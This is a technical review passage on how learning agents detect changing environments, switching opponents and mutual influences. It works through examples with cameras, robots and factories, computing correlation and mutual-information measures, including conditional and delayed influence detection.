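*Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) presents a method in which the agent creates models as it learns. Each model predicts the next state and reward, and the agent tracks how accurate each has been recently. It uses and updates only the most accurate model. If even that model's accuracy score falls below a threshold, the agent starts a new one. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) continues this approach with a formal statistical test for changes.

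### Opponents that switch strategy

Other methods explicitly treat the changing part of the environment as an opponent. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues describe one such method, DriftER, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*. It tracks prediction errors instead of rewards. The agent learns a model of its surroundings, including the opponent, and records whether each prediction was right. It calculates an upper estimate of its error rate, and if that estimate has risen in most of the last few steps, it discards the model and learns a new one.

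*Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) proves that DriftER detects switches in an opponent's strategy with high probability. In a simulated electricity market where a rival buyer raised its maximum bid from 20 to 34, DriftER took 33 time slots on average to detect the change, compared with 85 for an earlier method that compared whole models at fixed intervals. Both methods assume that the opponent does not change its behavior while the agent learns a model of it, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out. This assumption fails when the other agent learns continuously.

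Bayesian policy reuse is faster when the agent already knows the opponent's possible strategies. The agent assigns each strategy a probability. After every round, it multiplies each probability by how likely that strategy made the reward it just received, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose camera 1 is 90% sure that camera 2 still watches door A 80% of the time, and 10% sure that it now chooses at random. A round at door A without a reward has a probability of 0.2 if camera 2 still favors door A and 0.5 if it chooses at random. One such round lowers camera 1's confidence that camera 2 still favors door A from 90% to 78%, a second to 59% and a third to 37%.

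*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) extends this method into BPR+. BPR+ keeps every probability above zero, because multiplication could not raise a zero probability again. It also learns a new strategy when recent rewards fit none of the known ones.

One test of BPR+ used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 3 each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns nothing. The opponent switched strategies halfway through a 100-round game. Its possible strategies included "Bully", which always defects, and tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. BPR+ was given the possible strategies but not the time of the switch.

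When the opponent switched from tit-for-tat to Bully, BPR+ detected the change within three rounds because its reward for cooperating dropped. The opposite switch was much harder to detect. The best reply to Bully is to defect every time, which earns 1 per round. Tit-for-tat copies this defection, so after the switch the agent still earns 1 and gets no sign that cooperation would now earn 3. An agent that knew about the switch would average 2.0 over the whole game. Without exploration, BPR+ averaged 0.99, so it gained nothing from the switch. A version that explored more when its recent rewards were low averaged 1.67. Against the other opponents, where the switch either showed in the rewards or did not affect them, the same exploration lowered the average reward by at most 0.05 per round.

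An agent therefore has to keep trying actions that look inferior, even after it has found the best reply, or it may miss a change for the better. The prisoner's dilemma is also an easy setting for detection, since each player can work out the opponent's move from its own move and reward, whereas a camera with several neighbours cannot work out their actions this way.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) found that a version of policy reuse failed when the opponent also began to use policy reuse. Some later methods don't work for an agent that sees only its own rewards. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), for example, checks the opponent's observed actions against known policies.

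### Drift or response?

An agent cannot tell from any of these alarms whether its own behaviour caused the change. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call changes from outside causes passive and changes caused by the agent's past actions active. Both can occur together. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example of passive change and trading against other agents in a stock market as an example of active change.

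An agent should respond differently to changing rewards if its own actions are causing the change. Chandak and colleagues imagine a robot that gets a daily reward of 8 for walking while it does its task and 10 for running, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. If the robot assumes the decline has an outside cause, it will run every day, because running always brings a higher reward that day, and it will make the damage worse.

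An agent can test whether other agents respond to it by holding its policy fixed, changing it, and then changing it back. Suppose camera 1 watches door A for 100 rounds, door B for the next 100, and then door A again. Camera 2 is an independent learner with the usual settings (α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1). By the end of the first phase, camera 2 has learned to watch door A, and camera 1 earns 0.95 per round. When camera 1 moves to door B, its reward drops to 0.05 and stays there for about 22 rounds, until camera 2 switches to door B too. Camera 1's reward drops and recovers in the same way when it returns to door A.

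Camera 1's reward would have dropped the first time even if camera 2 were fixed facing door A, so that drop alone is no evidence that camera 2 was responding. The evidence is that camera 1's reward for choosing door A was 0.95 at the end of the first phase but 0.05 at the start of the third. If camera 2 had been fixed, the reward would have been the same both times.

Camera 2 might still have moved for an unrelated reason, at times that happened to fit the schedule. Camera 1 can guard against this by repeating the test in a random order. It could stay on door A for four blocks of rounds and on door B for another four, and try door A for a few rounds after each block. The eight blocks can be ordered in 70 ways, so if camera 2 does not respond to camera 1, the chance that all four trials after a B block yield lower rewards than all four after an A block is at most 1 in 70. The blocks must be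 long enough for camera 2 to adapt. If it averages all its past rewards, it might need a thousand rounds or more, and shorter blocks would wrongly suggest that it does not respond.

Weak responses require many more repetitions. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula for a similar problem, in which a prediction may change the outcome it predicts, as when a refused loan pushes a firm into bankruptcy. They assign predictions at random and compare how often an outcome occurs after each. If the two probabilities are p and q, the number of cases they need in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

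N = 3.84 × (p + q)(2 − p − q) / (2(p − q)²)

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, N is about 20. For 0.55 and 0.5 it is 766, and for 0.51 and 0.5 it is more than 19,000. These numbers are too low for reliable detection, because with exactly N cases the test still misses the effect about half the time. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Several rounds after the same block are not, so camera 1 would need N blocks rather than N rounds.

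*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes the published method most similar to the change-and-change-back test. The method checks whether a classifier's outputs alter the cases that reach it later. It divides the cases into two groups, labels one group 1 and the other 0, and swaps the labels after every 1,000 cases. If cases that match the current labels repeatedly become more common between swaps, the outputs are probably the cause.

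In simulations, the method reliably detected strong effects and usually ignored sudden outside changes, unless these happened more often than the label swaps. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no effect, although the statistical test used a 1% significance level. It can also give a wrong result when a slow outside change moves cases from one group to the other within a period. All the effects were artificial because Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real data set with a confirmed effect of this kind.

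Such tests also sacrifice some performance. In the door example, camera 1 loses about 20 points at each switch before its partner follows. Testing a classifier this way means deliberately giving some cases the wrong label, which may be unacceptable in medicine or lending.

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) uses a similar comparison to tell whether a response is friendly or hostile. In each of 1,000 rounds, a simulated environment hides one reward behind one of two arms, and the agent picks an arm. The agent either flips a coin each time or picks arm 1 for the first 500 rounds and arm 2 for the rest. Both strategies use each arm about equally often, so both average about 0.5 rewards per round in an indifferent environment. By the paper's formulas, the second strategy, which is predictable, averages about 0.72 in a friendly environment and about 0.28 in a hostile one. Outside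 drift could produce the same result, for instance if arm 1 happened to be better in the first half, so the order of the arms would again have to vary at random.

### What a response does not reveal

A positive result shows that the agent's past behaviour affects its later conditions, but not that another agent is responsible. Chandak and colleagues' robot would get a positive result from its own worn motors, at least in the first comparison. Worn motors do not recover when the robot goes back to walking, but some partners don't return to their old behaviour either, so a failure to reverse does not distinguish wear from an adapting partner. Even if another agent is responsible, the test does not identify which one. If camera 1 had four neighbours, its reward would rise by the same amount whichever of them had followed it to door B.

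A negative result does not rule out an influence, because the test detects only loops, in which the agent affects others and their reactions affect it in turn. In the factory example, the first station influences the second but not the other way round. However often the second station varies its own settings, changes at the first will look like outside drift.

If an agent's behavior never changes, its influence on other agents causes no drift. Rudolph and colleagues describe two robots that can each push or pull a box too heavy for either to move alone. If one robot always pushes, the other earns a reward whenever it pushes too. Its rewards would be the same if the box were light enough for one robot to move, so it cannot discover that it depends on the other robot until something makes that robot stop pushing.

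## Measuring how far another agent's settings affect one's own reward

To work out which neighbour caused a change in its rewards, an agent needs a record of each neighbour's settings at the time. It can then check whether its rewards tend to be higher or lower when a particular neighbour uses a particular setting. Rudolph and colleagues based their detection method on this comparison.

### The five steps

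Rudolph divides the method into five steps, which each agent carries out for itself:

1. **Observe.** In every time step, the agent records its own configuration and its own reward. An outside observer can keep this record instead.
2. **Distribute.** The agent sends its configuration to the other agents and receives theirs. It can keep its reward to itself.
3. **Estimate.** For each component of each other agent's configuration, such as camera 2's pan angle, the agent calculates how strongly its own reward depends on that component. This requires rewards and settings from the same time steps.
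4. **Evaluate.** The agent decides which of the resulting values are high enough to count as influences.
5. **Adapt.** A designer, or the agent's own learning algorithm, takes the influential components into account.

Engineers can run a prototype for a while, log everything and analyse the log afterwards. Agents in operation repeat the steps in a loop, but they don't have to recalculate after every sample, because one more seldom changes the result.

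The method measures influence in each direction separately. It compares A's reward with B's settings to find B's influence on A, and B's reward with A's settings to find A's influence on B. It can therefore detect that the first station in a factory influences the second but not the other way round.

Rudolph suggests several ways to do the evaluation step. A fixed threshold is simple, but no single threshold suits every application. Ranking the neighbours by influence needs no threshold, but one neighbour will rank first even if none has any effect. The agent can also compare each neighbour's measured influence with that of a simulated agent that has the same settings but affects nothing.

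*Detecting practically significant dependencies in metric spaces via distance correlations* (2024) argues that testing whether two variables are dependent at all may not be sensible, because some slight dependence usually exists. It proposes testing whether the dependence exceeds a chosen minimum. This suits learning agents, since an influence too weak to change an agent's best action is hardly worth adapting to, but whoever runs the test must still choose the minimum.

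### The box example

The two robots with the heavy box show how the estimation step works. Each robot can push or pull, and each earns 1 if both push and 0 otherwise. Suppose both choose at random, independently and with equal probability. The four combinations of choices then have a probability of 0.25 each, and robot A earns a reward in only one of them. The probabilities for B's setting and A's reward are:

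| | A earns 1 | A earns 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pushes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B pulls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

The sum runs over all combinations of a setting x and a reward y. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables were independent. For example, B would push and A would earn 1 in 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of steps if they were independent, but this happens in 25% of steps. The four terms are:

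- B pushes, A earns 1: 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.125) = 0.250
- B pushes, A earns 0: 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.375) = −0.146
- B pulls, A earns 1: 0, because this never happens
- B pulls, A earns 0: 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.375) = 0.208

The terms add up to 0.31 bits, which is how much knowing B's setting reduces the uncertainty about A's next reward. Someone who knows only that A earns a reward a quarter of the time has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If B pulls, none remains. If B pushes, the reward depends entirely on A's own choice, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, 0.31 less than the original 0.81.

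If the box were light enough for A to push alone, A's reward would be 1 in half of the cases, whatever B did. All four combinations would then have a probability of 0.25, and every logarithm would be zero, so the mutual information would be zero too.

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can't tell from its value alone whether B's setting affects A's reward or A's reward affects B's setting. Here we know the direction because B chooses its setting at random. Learning agents don't choose this way, so their settings and rewards can be associated even when neither influences the other.

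### Seven measures of dependence

A robot in operation doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to estimate the dependence from samples. *Comparison of Dependency Measures for the Detection of Mutual Influences* (Rudolph, Hihn and colleagues, 2016) compares existing techniques for doing this on simulated robots and cameras. Rudolph's dissertation tests seven measures, which differ in the shapes of dependence they can detect, the kinds of setting they suit and the computing time they need.

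An example with two cameras shows the differences. Camera 1 always watches a person. Camera 2 points at 60, 90 or 120 degrees equally often and sees the person only at 90 degrees. Camera 1's reward is therefore 0, 1 and 0 at camera 2's three angles, so camera 2's angle completely determines it.

**Pearson correlation** is the most familiar measure. For N pairs of a setting xᵢ and a reward yᵢ, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

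r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The result lies between −1 and 1. Agents should compare absolute values, because a neighbour that lowers their reward matters as much as one that raises it. The calculation takes very little computation, and an agent can update r after each step without storing any samples by keeping six running totals (the number of samples and the sums of x, y, x², y² and xy). But Pearson correlation measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. In the three-angle example it is exactly 0, because the rise in reward from 60 to 90 degrees cancels out the fall from 90 to 120.

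**Kendall and Spearman rank correlation** use only the order of the values. Kendall's measure goes through all pairs of samples. A pair is concordant if the sample with the higher setting also has the higher reward, and discordant if it has the lower reward. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1) / 2)

Spearman's measure replaces each value with its rank and calculates the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Spearman's and Kendall's measures can both find any monotone dependence, in which the reward keeps rising or keeps falling as the setting increases. Suppose buffer sizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilobytes on one router give its neighbour throughputs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Both rank correlations are 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0.82. In the three-angle example, both rank correlations are 0. Rudolph rates Kendall's measure as fairly fast, although applying the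 formula directly requires 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 samples.

**Distance correlation** can find dependences of any shape. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, proved that it is zero only if the two variables are independent. To calculate it, we first list the distance between every two settings, aⱼₖ = |xⱼ − xₖ|, and between every two rewards, bⱼₖ = |yⱼ − yₖ|. From each distance we subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. This gives Aⱼₖ and Bⱼₖ, and the squared distance covariance is

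V²(X, Y) = (1 / N²) × Σ Aⱼₖ × Bⱼₖ

Dividing V²(X, Y) by √(V²(X, X) × V²(Y, Y)) and taking the square root gives the distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1. The division also removes the units, so an agent can compare a pan angle in degrees with a zoom in millimetres. For the three angles, the distance correlation is 0.56.

In simulations by Székely and colleagues, a test based on this measure found non-monotone dependences better than the alternatives did and still did well on normally distributed data. Its main disadvantage is computing time. Ten thousand samples require two tables of 100 million distances each, and every new sample changes the tables' means.

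**Discrete mutual information** is the measure from the box example, with the probabilities estimated by counting how often each combination occurs. It can find dependencies of any shape, and an agent only has to add 1 to a count after each step. For the three angles it gives 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the reward.

Mutual information is also the only one of the seven measures that needs neither an order nor a distance between settings. Rudolph and Tomforde distinguish nominal settings, which are categories without an order, from ordinal settings such as low, medium and high, and from real-valued ones. A choice among three drills is nominal. Suppose drill B gives a reward of 1 and drills A and C give 0. If an engineer numbers drills A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, the Pearson correlation is 0, but if the numbers are 0, 2 and 1, it is 0.87. The mutual information is 0.92 bits with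 either numbering.

Discrete mutual information has two weaknesses. First, its maximum depends on how many values a setting can take, so comparing different settings can be misleading. A two-way switch can provide at most 1 bit, while a choice of 16 buffer sizes can provide up to 4. Second, it relies on counting repeated values, and a real-valued setting such as an angle hardly ever takes exactly the same value twice. An engineer can group the angles into ranges, called bins, but the result depends on the choice of bins. For example, if each of 16 samples has its own bin for both setting and reward, the estimate is 4 bits whether or not the two are related.

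**Continuous mutual information** avoids bins by using the distances between samples. The method that Rudolph uses comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*. We plot each sample as a point, with the setting on one axis and the reward on the other. For each point, we find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. We then count how many other points lie closer than this in setting alone (nₓ) and in reward alone (n_y). The estimate is

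I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If setting and reward are strongly dependent, points with similar settings also have similar rewards, so the k-th neighbour is very near and both counts are small. With 1,000 samples and k = 3, counts of about 50 in each direction give an estimate near zero, while counts of about 20 give 2.6 bits, after dividing the formula's result by 0.693 to convert it from natural logarithms to bits.

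*Evaluation of Mutual Information Estimators for Time Series* (2009) describes this method as data-efficient but notes that searching for neighbours takes extra computing time. The derivation also assumes that the data have a smooth density, which settings with only a few possible values lack.

**The maximal information coefficient (MIC)** chooses the bins automatically. It tries different grids of nₓ by n_y bins, calculates the discrete mutual information for each and keeps the highest normalised value:

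MIC = max over nₓ × n_y < B of I / log₂(min(nₓ, n_y))

The division keeps the result between 0 and 1. The limit B prevents the search from giving every sample its own bin. *Mutual Influences in Interwoven Systems and their detection* (Sasankan, 2018) gives the standard choice as B = N^0.6, which allows up to 15 cells for 100 samples and 95 for 2,000. There are far too many possible grids to test them all, so programs search only some of them. An agent cannot update the result step by step.

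The table compares the measures on the two examples. The values are those that an agent would approach with many samples.

| Measure | Dependences it can find | Computing cost | Box | Three angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Linear | Very low | 0.58 | 0 |
| Kendall rank correlation | Monotone | Low to moderate | 0.25 | 0 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Monotone | Low | 0.58 | 0 |
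| Distance correlation | Any | High | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Discrete mutual information | Any | Very low | 0.31 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Continuous mutual information | Any | High | Unsuitable data | Unsuitable data |
| MIC | Any | High | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Kendall's value for the box is low because three quarters of all pairs of samples have the same setting or the same reward, and these pairs count as neither concordant nor discordant. The low value is not a problem if the agent compares Kendall values only with other Kendall values.

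### Tests on the box and the cameras

Rudolph tested all seven measures on the box in 100 simulated runs, with "push" and "pull" coded as numbers. In each run, both robots chose at random. A measure was correct if its value for B's influence on A was higher than its value for an imaginary robot that also chose at random but had no effect.

Six of the measures were correct in all 100 runs by 40 steps, and in the great majority of runs by 15. After 40 steps, A has earned about ten rewards, and B was pushing every time. The chance that the notional robot was also pushing all ten times is 1 in 1,024, which is why so few steps are enough.

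Continuous mutual information took longer, but it too was eventually correct in every run. Rudolph attributes the delay to the discrete values. The robots' data contain only three distinct points: B pushes and A earns 1, B pushes and A earns 0, and B pulls and A earns 0. Most samples therefore have many exact copies, so the distance to their k-th neighbour is zero. The estimate then depends only on k and N, unless the program adds a tiny random amount to every value to separate the copies. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops a nearest-neighbour method for data that mix discrete and continuous values, which would suit a camera with real-valued angles and whole-number rewards.

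The camera test used the three-camera layout with camera 3 isolated, and the cameras again earned rewards for objects that at least two of them saw. The objects moved through the space between cameras 1 and 2. In each step, every camera took a random pan angle from 0 to 360 degrees, a random tilt from 120 to 180 degrees and a random zoom from 12 to 18. Rudolph ran the simulation ten times and checked, separately for pan, tilt and zoom, whether camera 2's influence on camera 1 was higher than camera 3's under each measure. The test left out discrete mutual information because the settings were real-valued.

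For pan and tilt, most measures were correct in all ten runs after a few hundred steps. Distance correlation did best on pan, while MIC and continuous mutual information needed more samples. For zoom, MIC detected the influence fairly reliably, but the other measures gave no clear result within 2,000 steps. Rudolph's explanation is that pan and tilt determine whether camera 1 gets any reward, whereas zoom usually changes only how much it gets.

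The cameras predictably need a few hundred steps, while the box needs only a few dozen. B's choice decides half of all outcomes for robot A, but two cameras pointing in random directions seldom see the same object, so most of camera 1's rewards are zero and carry little information.

Ten runs are too few to compare the measures closely, since random guessing would be right in at least eight of them about 5% of the time. The test also only compares the influence of two cameras, so even a perfect score doesn't show how often an agent would report an influence from camera 3 if it had no camera 2 for comparison.

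### Computing and communication costs

With n agents and k components per configuration, each agent has to check k components of each of the n − 1 others, so the whole network needs n(n − 1)k estimates each time it updates its results. Six cameras with three settings each need 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 estimates. In their 2019 article, Rudolph and colleagues report that simulating six such cameras for 150,000 steps took about 1.9 hours on a desktop computer. That is about 46 milliseconds per step, including the simulation and the learning, so detection alone must take less time.

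Communication grows at the same rate. If every camera sends its three settings to the five others, each sends 15 values per step, and all six together send 90. With 100 cameras, the total would be 29,700 values per step, which could overload a wireless network that also carries the cameras' ordinary traffic.

The work decreases over time, because agents can stop checking a component once they have found its influence and started to account for it. Rudolph also suggests checking neighbours one at a time. Each of the six cameras would then make 3 estimates per round instead of 15. This spreads the work out without reducing the total, and an influential neighbour at the end of the queue goes unnoticed for longer.

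Cameras can influence each other only if their views can overlap, so it makes sense to start with the nearest neighbours. Checking only the four nearest neighbours of each camera in a network of 100 would reduce the number of estimates from 29,700 to 1,200. The same shortcut could miss the most important influences in a computer network, where a distant server may matter more than an adjacent one.

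Agents could also send their rewards instead of their settings. Camera 1 would send one number to each of the other five cameras, for a total of 5 values per step instead of 15. Each of those cameras would then calculate its own influence on camera 1. Rudolph points out that this works only if the agents trust each other and are willing to share their computing power. It is therefore more practical for cameras with a single owner than for machines that belong to competing companies.

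Distance correlation could further reduce the number of estimates, because Székely and colleagues define it for vectors of any length. A camera could treat a neighbour's pan, tilt and zoom as a single point, after putting them on comparable scales. It would then need one estimate per neighbour instead of three, which reduces the total for the six cameras from 90 to 30. These estimates would show which neighbour matters, but not which of its settings.

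### Choosing a measure

Which measures are suitable depends on the type of setting. For nominal settings with more than two options, discrete mutual information is the safest because the result doesn't depend on how an engineer numbers the options. With only two options, the numbering can change only the sign of the result, so the other measures could also handle "push" and "pull". For ordinal settings, every measure except continuous mutual information worked well in Rudolph's tests. For real-valued settings, only discrete mutual information is unsuitable.

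The choice of measure also depends on the likely shape of the dependence. A designer who knows that reward always rises or always falls as a setting increases can use a rank correlation. If the best setting might lie in the middle of the range, as with a camera that has to point at a particular spot, the agent needs one of the measures that can detect a dependence of any shape.

Designers often don't know the shape of a dependence in advance, so Rudolph recommends working in stages. The agent first runs a fast measure, such as Pearson correlation, on all its neighbours. It then runs a more powerful but slower one, such as distance correlation or MIC, only on the settings for which the first detected no dependence. With six cameras, if the fast measure detects 60 of the 90 possible dependences, only 30 slow calculations remain. Working in stages reduces computation much less in a large network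 where most agents don't influence each other, because the fast measure detects nothing in most cases.

An agent with spare computing power can instead run several measures and accept an influence only if most of them detect it. This reduces false alarms, but it would reject the influence in the three-angle example if all seven measures counted equally, since three of them give zero and continuous mutual information is unreliable on such data. Even when every measure gives zero, a neighbour may have an influence that appears only in combination with another setting or after a delay.

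## Finding influences that appear only in combination or after a delay

Two robots work a two-man saw. When the saw is at the left end of its stroke, it moves only if the left robot pushes and the right robot pulls. At the right end, it moves only if the left robot pulls and the right robot pushes. Each robot earns 1 if the saw moves and 0 otherwise. Neither can earn anything without the other, but directly comparing one robot's settings with the other's rewards shows no influence. Rudolph uses this example to explain conditioning, which means measuring the dependence separately for each value of a third variable.

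### Why the basic method misses the saw

Suppose both robots choose at random and the saw is at each end half the time. The probabilities for the right robot's setting and the left robot's reward are then:

| | Left robot earns 1 | Left robot earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right robot pushes | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Right robot pulls | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The left robot earns a reward a quarter of the time whether its partner pushes or pulls. Its reward is independent of its partner's action, so their mutual information is exactly 0, and any other dependency measure applied to the two would also fail to detect an influence, however many samples the robot collected.

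The picture changes if we keep only the steps in which the left robot pushed:

| | Left robot earns 1 | Left robot earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right robot pushes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right robot pulls | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are the probabilities from the box example with "push" and "pull" exchanged, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits. The steps in which the left robot pulled are the mirror image and also give 0.31 bits. Conditional mutual information is the average of these values, weighted by how often each case occurs:

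0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.31 bits

Rudolph's dissertation gives this weighted formula but then adds the two values instead of averaging them, and so reports 0.62. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that the right robot has an influence. But a sum grows with the number of cases, so an agent using sums could not fairly compare a value from two cases with one from 32.

If a measure is signed, the agent has to take its absolute values before averaging, because positive and negative values can cancel. For example, with "push" coded as 1 and "pull" as 0, the Pearson correlation between the right robot's setting and the left robot's reward is −0.58 when the left robot pushes and 0.58 when it pulls, so the average is 0.

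Rudolph ran the saw 100 times and compared the right robot with a hypothetical robot whose choices had no effect. Without conditioning, the real robot scored higher in only 30% to 50% of runs. Guessing would give 50%, but Rudolph counted ties, which were common, as failures. With conditioning, the measures were right in nearly every run after 30 steps, almost as fast as with the box. Continuous mutual information was again the exception and needed about 90 steps.

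The left robot would learn more if it also recorded where the saw was. When it pushes with the saw at the left end, or pulls with the saw at the right end, its partner's choice determines whether the saw moves and provides 1 bit of information. In the other two cases the saw cannot move, so the partner's choice provides no information. The average over the four cases is 0.5 bits.

### Cameras with objects on every side

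A pan angle can take any value from 0 to 360 degrees, so a camera cannot measure the dependence for each angle separately. Rudolph splits the range in two. To measure the influence of camera 2's pan, camera 1 puts samples taken when its own pan was below 180 degrees in one bucket and the rest in another. It then measures the dependence in each bucket and combines the results. The approximation is rough because angles as different as 10 and 170 degrees share a bucket, but each bucket keeps about half the samples.

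The neighbour's other settings can matter too. For example, camera 2's pan may have no effect when its tilt points the lens at the ground. Camera 1 therefore needs to condition on five components: its own pan, tilt and zoom, and camera 2's tilt and zoom. Splitting each in two gives 2⁵ = 32 buckets.

Rudolph's second camera scenario shows when this is necessary. The three cameras are in the same positions as in the first scenario, with camera 3 still isolated, but the objects now arrive from the north and south and pass all around cameras 1 and 2 instead of crossing only the space between them. In ten runs with random settings, the basic method failed to detect the influence of camera 2's pan within 2,000 steps, and Pearson correlation missed the tilt as well. With 32 buckets, these problems disappeared.

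The likely reason is that the value of camera 2's pan angle now depends on where camera 1 is looking. When all the objects were in one place, camera 2 helped by pointing there. With objects on every side, it helps only if camera 1 is looking at the same area, just as pulling the saw helps only if the partner pushes. Tests on the first layout would not have revealed that the basic method fails on the second.

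Conditioning leaves far fewer samples for each estimate. In a later experiment, Rudolph used 3,000 samples with 32 buckets, or about 94 per bucket. Splitting each component into three parts instead of two would give 243 buckets with about 12 samples each, and restoring 94 per bucket would take almost 23,000 samples. Rudolph therefore recommends starting with two parts per component and adding more only if the agent finds no influence. About 100 samples per bucket were enough for the cameras, though other applications may need more.

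Small buckets also make estimates of mutual information too high. If a setting with 12 values has no effect on a reward with three values, the estimate averages roughly 0.005 bits from 3,000 samples and about 0.17 bits from 94. Averaging over all the buckets doesn't remove this error, and an agent with a fixed threshold could easily mistake it for an influence. A notional agent is a better standard of comparison, provided the analysis sorts its samples into the same buckets, because its estimates are then too high by about the same amount.

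### Partners that matter only together

The same approach works when the third variable belongs to another agent, as with the two robot arms that hold a workpiece for a third arm to drill. According to Rudolph, looking at only one of the holding arms is not enough to detect the influence.

Whether that is true depends on how the arms' actions combine and how often each action occurs. Suppose the drilling succeeds only if both arms hold on, and each does so half the time at random. The measured influence of either arm alone is then 0.31 bits, so the basic method would find both. If the second arm holds on only 5% of the time, the first arm's value drops to about 0.025 bits, even though its choice determines whether the drilling succeeds whenever the second arm is holding. Suppose instead that each arm grips the workpiece either high or low at random, and the drilling succeeds only if the grips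 match. Each arm's measured influence is then exactly 0 bits alone, but 1 bit when conditioned on the other arm's grip.

It is hard to know which partners to combine. In a network of 100 cameras, each camera has 99 possible partners, 4,851 possible pairs of partners, and 156,849 possible groups of three. An agent can realistically search every combination only if it first narrows down the candidates. If it considers only four near neighbours, for example, there are six pairs.

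In the main experiments of *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents running on a language model each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth, so they had to react differently from one another. For every pair, Riedl measured synergy, which is how much the two current guesses together predicted about the pair's next guesses beyond what either guess predicted alone. To keep the estimates reliable, Riedl sorted the guesses into only two bins and limited this measure to pairs.

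Groups in all conditions showed signs of synergy, but their guesses complemented one another in a way that served the goal only when each agent had a persona and was told to think about what the others might do. Synergy therefore doesn't imply useful cooperation. Riedl makes no claim about causal direction beyond the order of events in time.

### Influences that arrive late

Rudolph illustrates delayed influence with a car factory and a fish farm some kilometres downstream. The factory runs on solar power when the sun shines and otherwise on an oil-burning generator, which pollutes the river. The farm has an electric filter that is expensive to run. If the generator runs from t₁ to t₂ and the water takes x steps to reach the farm, the filter should run from t₁ + x to t₂ + x. The farm therefore needs to learn both that the factory affects its fish and how long the effect takes to arrive.

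Rudolph, Hihn and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Discovering Delayed Mutual Influences in Organic Computing Systems*, presented a technique for detecting such influences. In the version in Rudolph's dissertation, the agent runs a bank of detectors, one for each possible delay, that all use the same reward but pair it with settings of different ages. If rₜ is the agent's reward at step t and cₜ is the neighbour's setting, the samples are:

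| Detector | Sample at step t | Sample at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | (rₜ, cₜ) | (r₈, c₈) |
| Delay of 1 | (rₜ, cₜ₋₁) | (r₈, c₇) |
| Delay of 5 | (rₜ, cₜ₋₅) | (r₈, c₃) |
| Delay of k | (rₜ, cₜ₋ₖ) | (r₈, c₈₋ₖ) |

Each detector then applies an ordinary dependency measure. The agents send no extra messages because each can store the settings it has already received. However, checking delays of 0 to 10 steps requires computing 11 times as many estimates, or 990 instead of 90 for six cameras.

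Rudolph tested the detectors on a simulated smart factory with two stations, each with two workbenches. Trolleys carry workpieces between the workbenches on a track, and a robot arm moves workpieces from the left station to the right one. A new workpiece enters at each step and needs tool 2, then later tool 5. The upper left bench can use tool 1 or 2 or stand idle, and the upper right bench can use tool 5 or 6 or stand idle. A bench earns 1 for choosing the correct tool for the workpiece in front of it. All the benches chose at random. A workpiece took five steps to travel from the upper left bench to the upper right one.

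In 100 runs of 700 steps, Rudolph measured the left bench's influence on the right bench's reward at delays of 0 to 9 steps. At a delay of 5, Pearson correlation and the maximal information coefficient were higher for the real bench than for a notional one in every run. At every other delay, the real bench scored higher in about half the runs, as expected by chance. Continuous mutual information did not detect the influence at any delay because the tool numbers are discrete. Conditioning on the right bench's own tool made little difference because the left bench's best choice is the same whatever the right bench does.

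Pearson correlation worked partly by luck, because the left bench's useful tool had the highest of its three numbers. If the tool's number had been the middle one, the correlation would have been about zero even at the correct delay, as in the example of the three drills.

A single run also needs a stricter rule than the real bench beating a notional one at some delay. If there were no influence and the results at ten delays were independent, the real bench would still beat the notional one at one or more delays about 99.9% of the time. Comparing the highest of the real bench's ten values with the highest of the notional bench's ten would be fairer.

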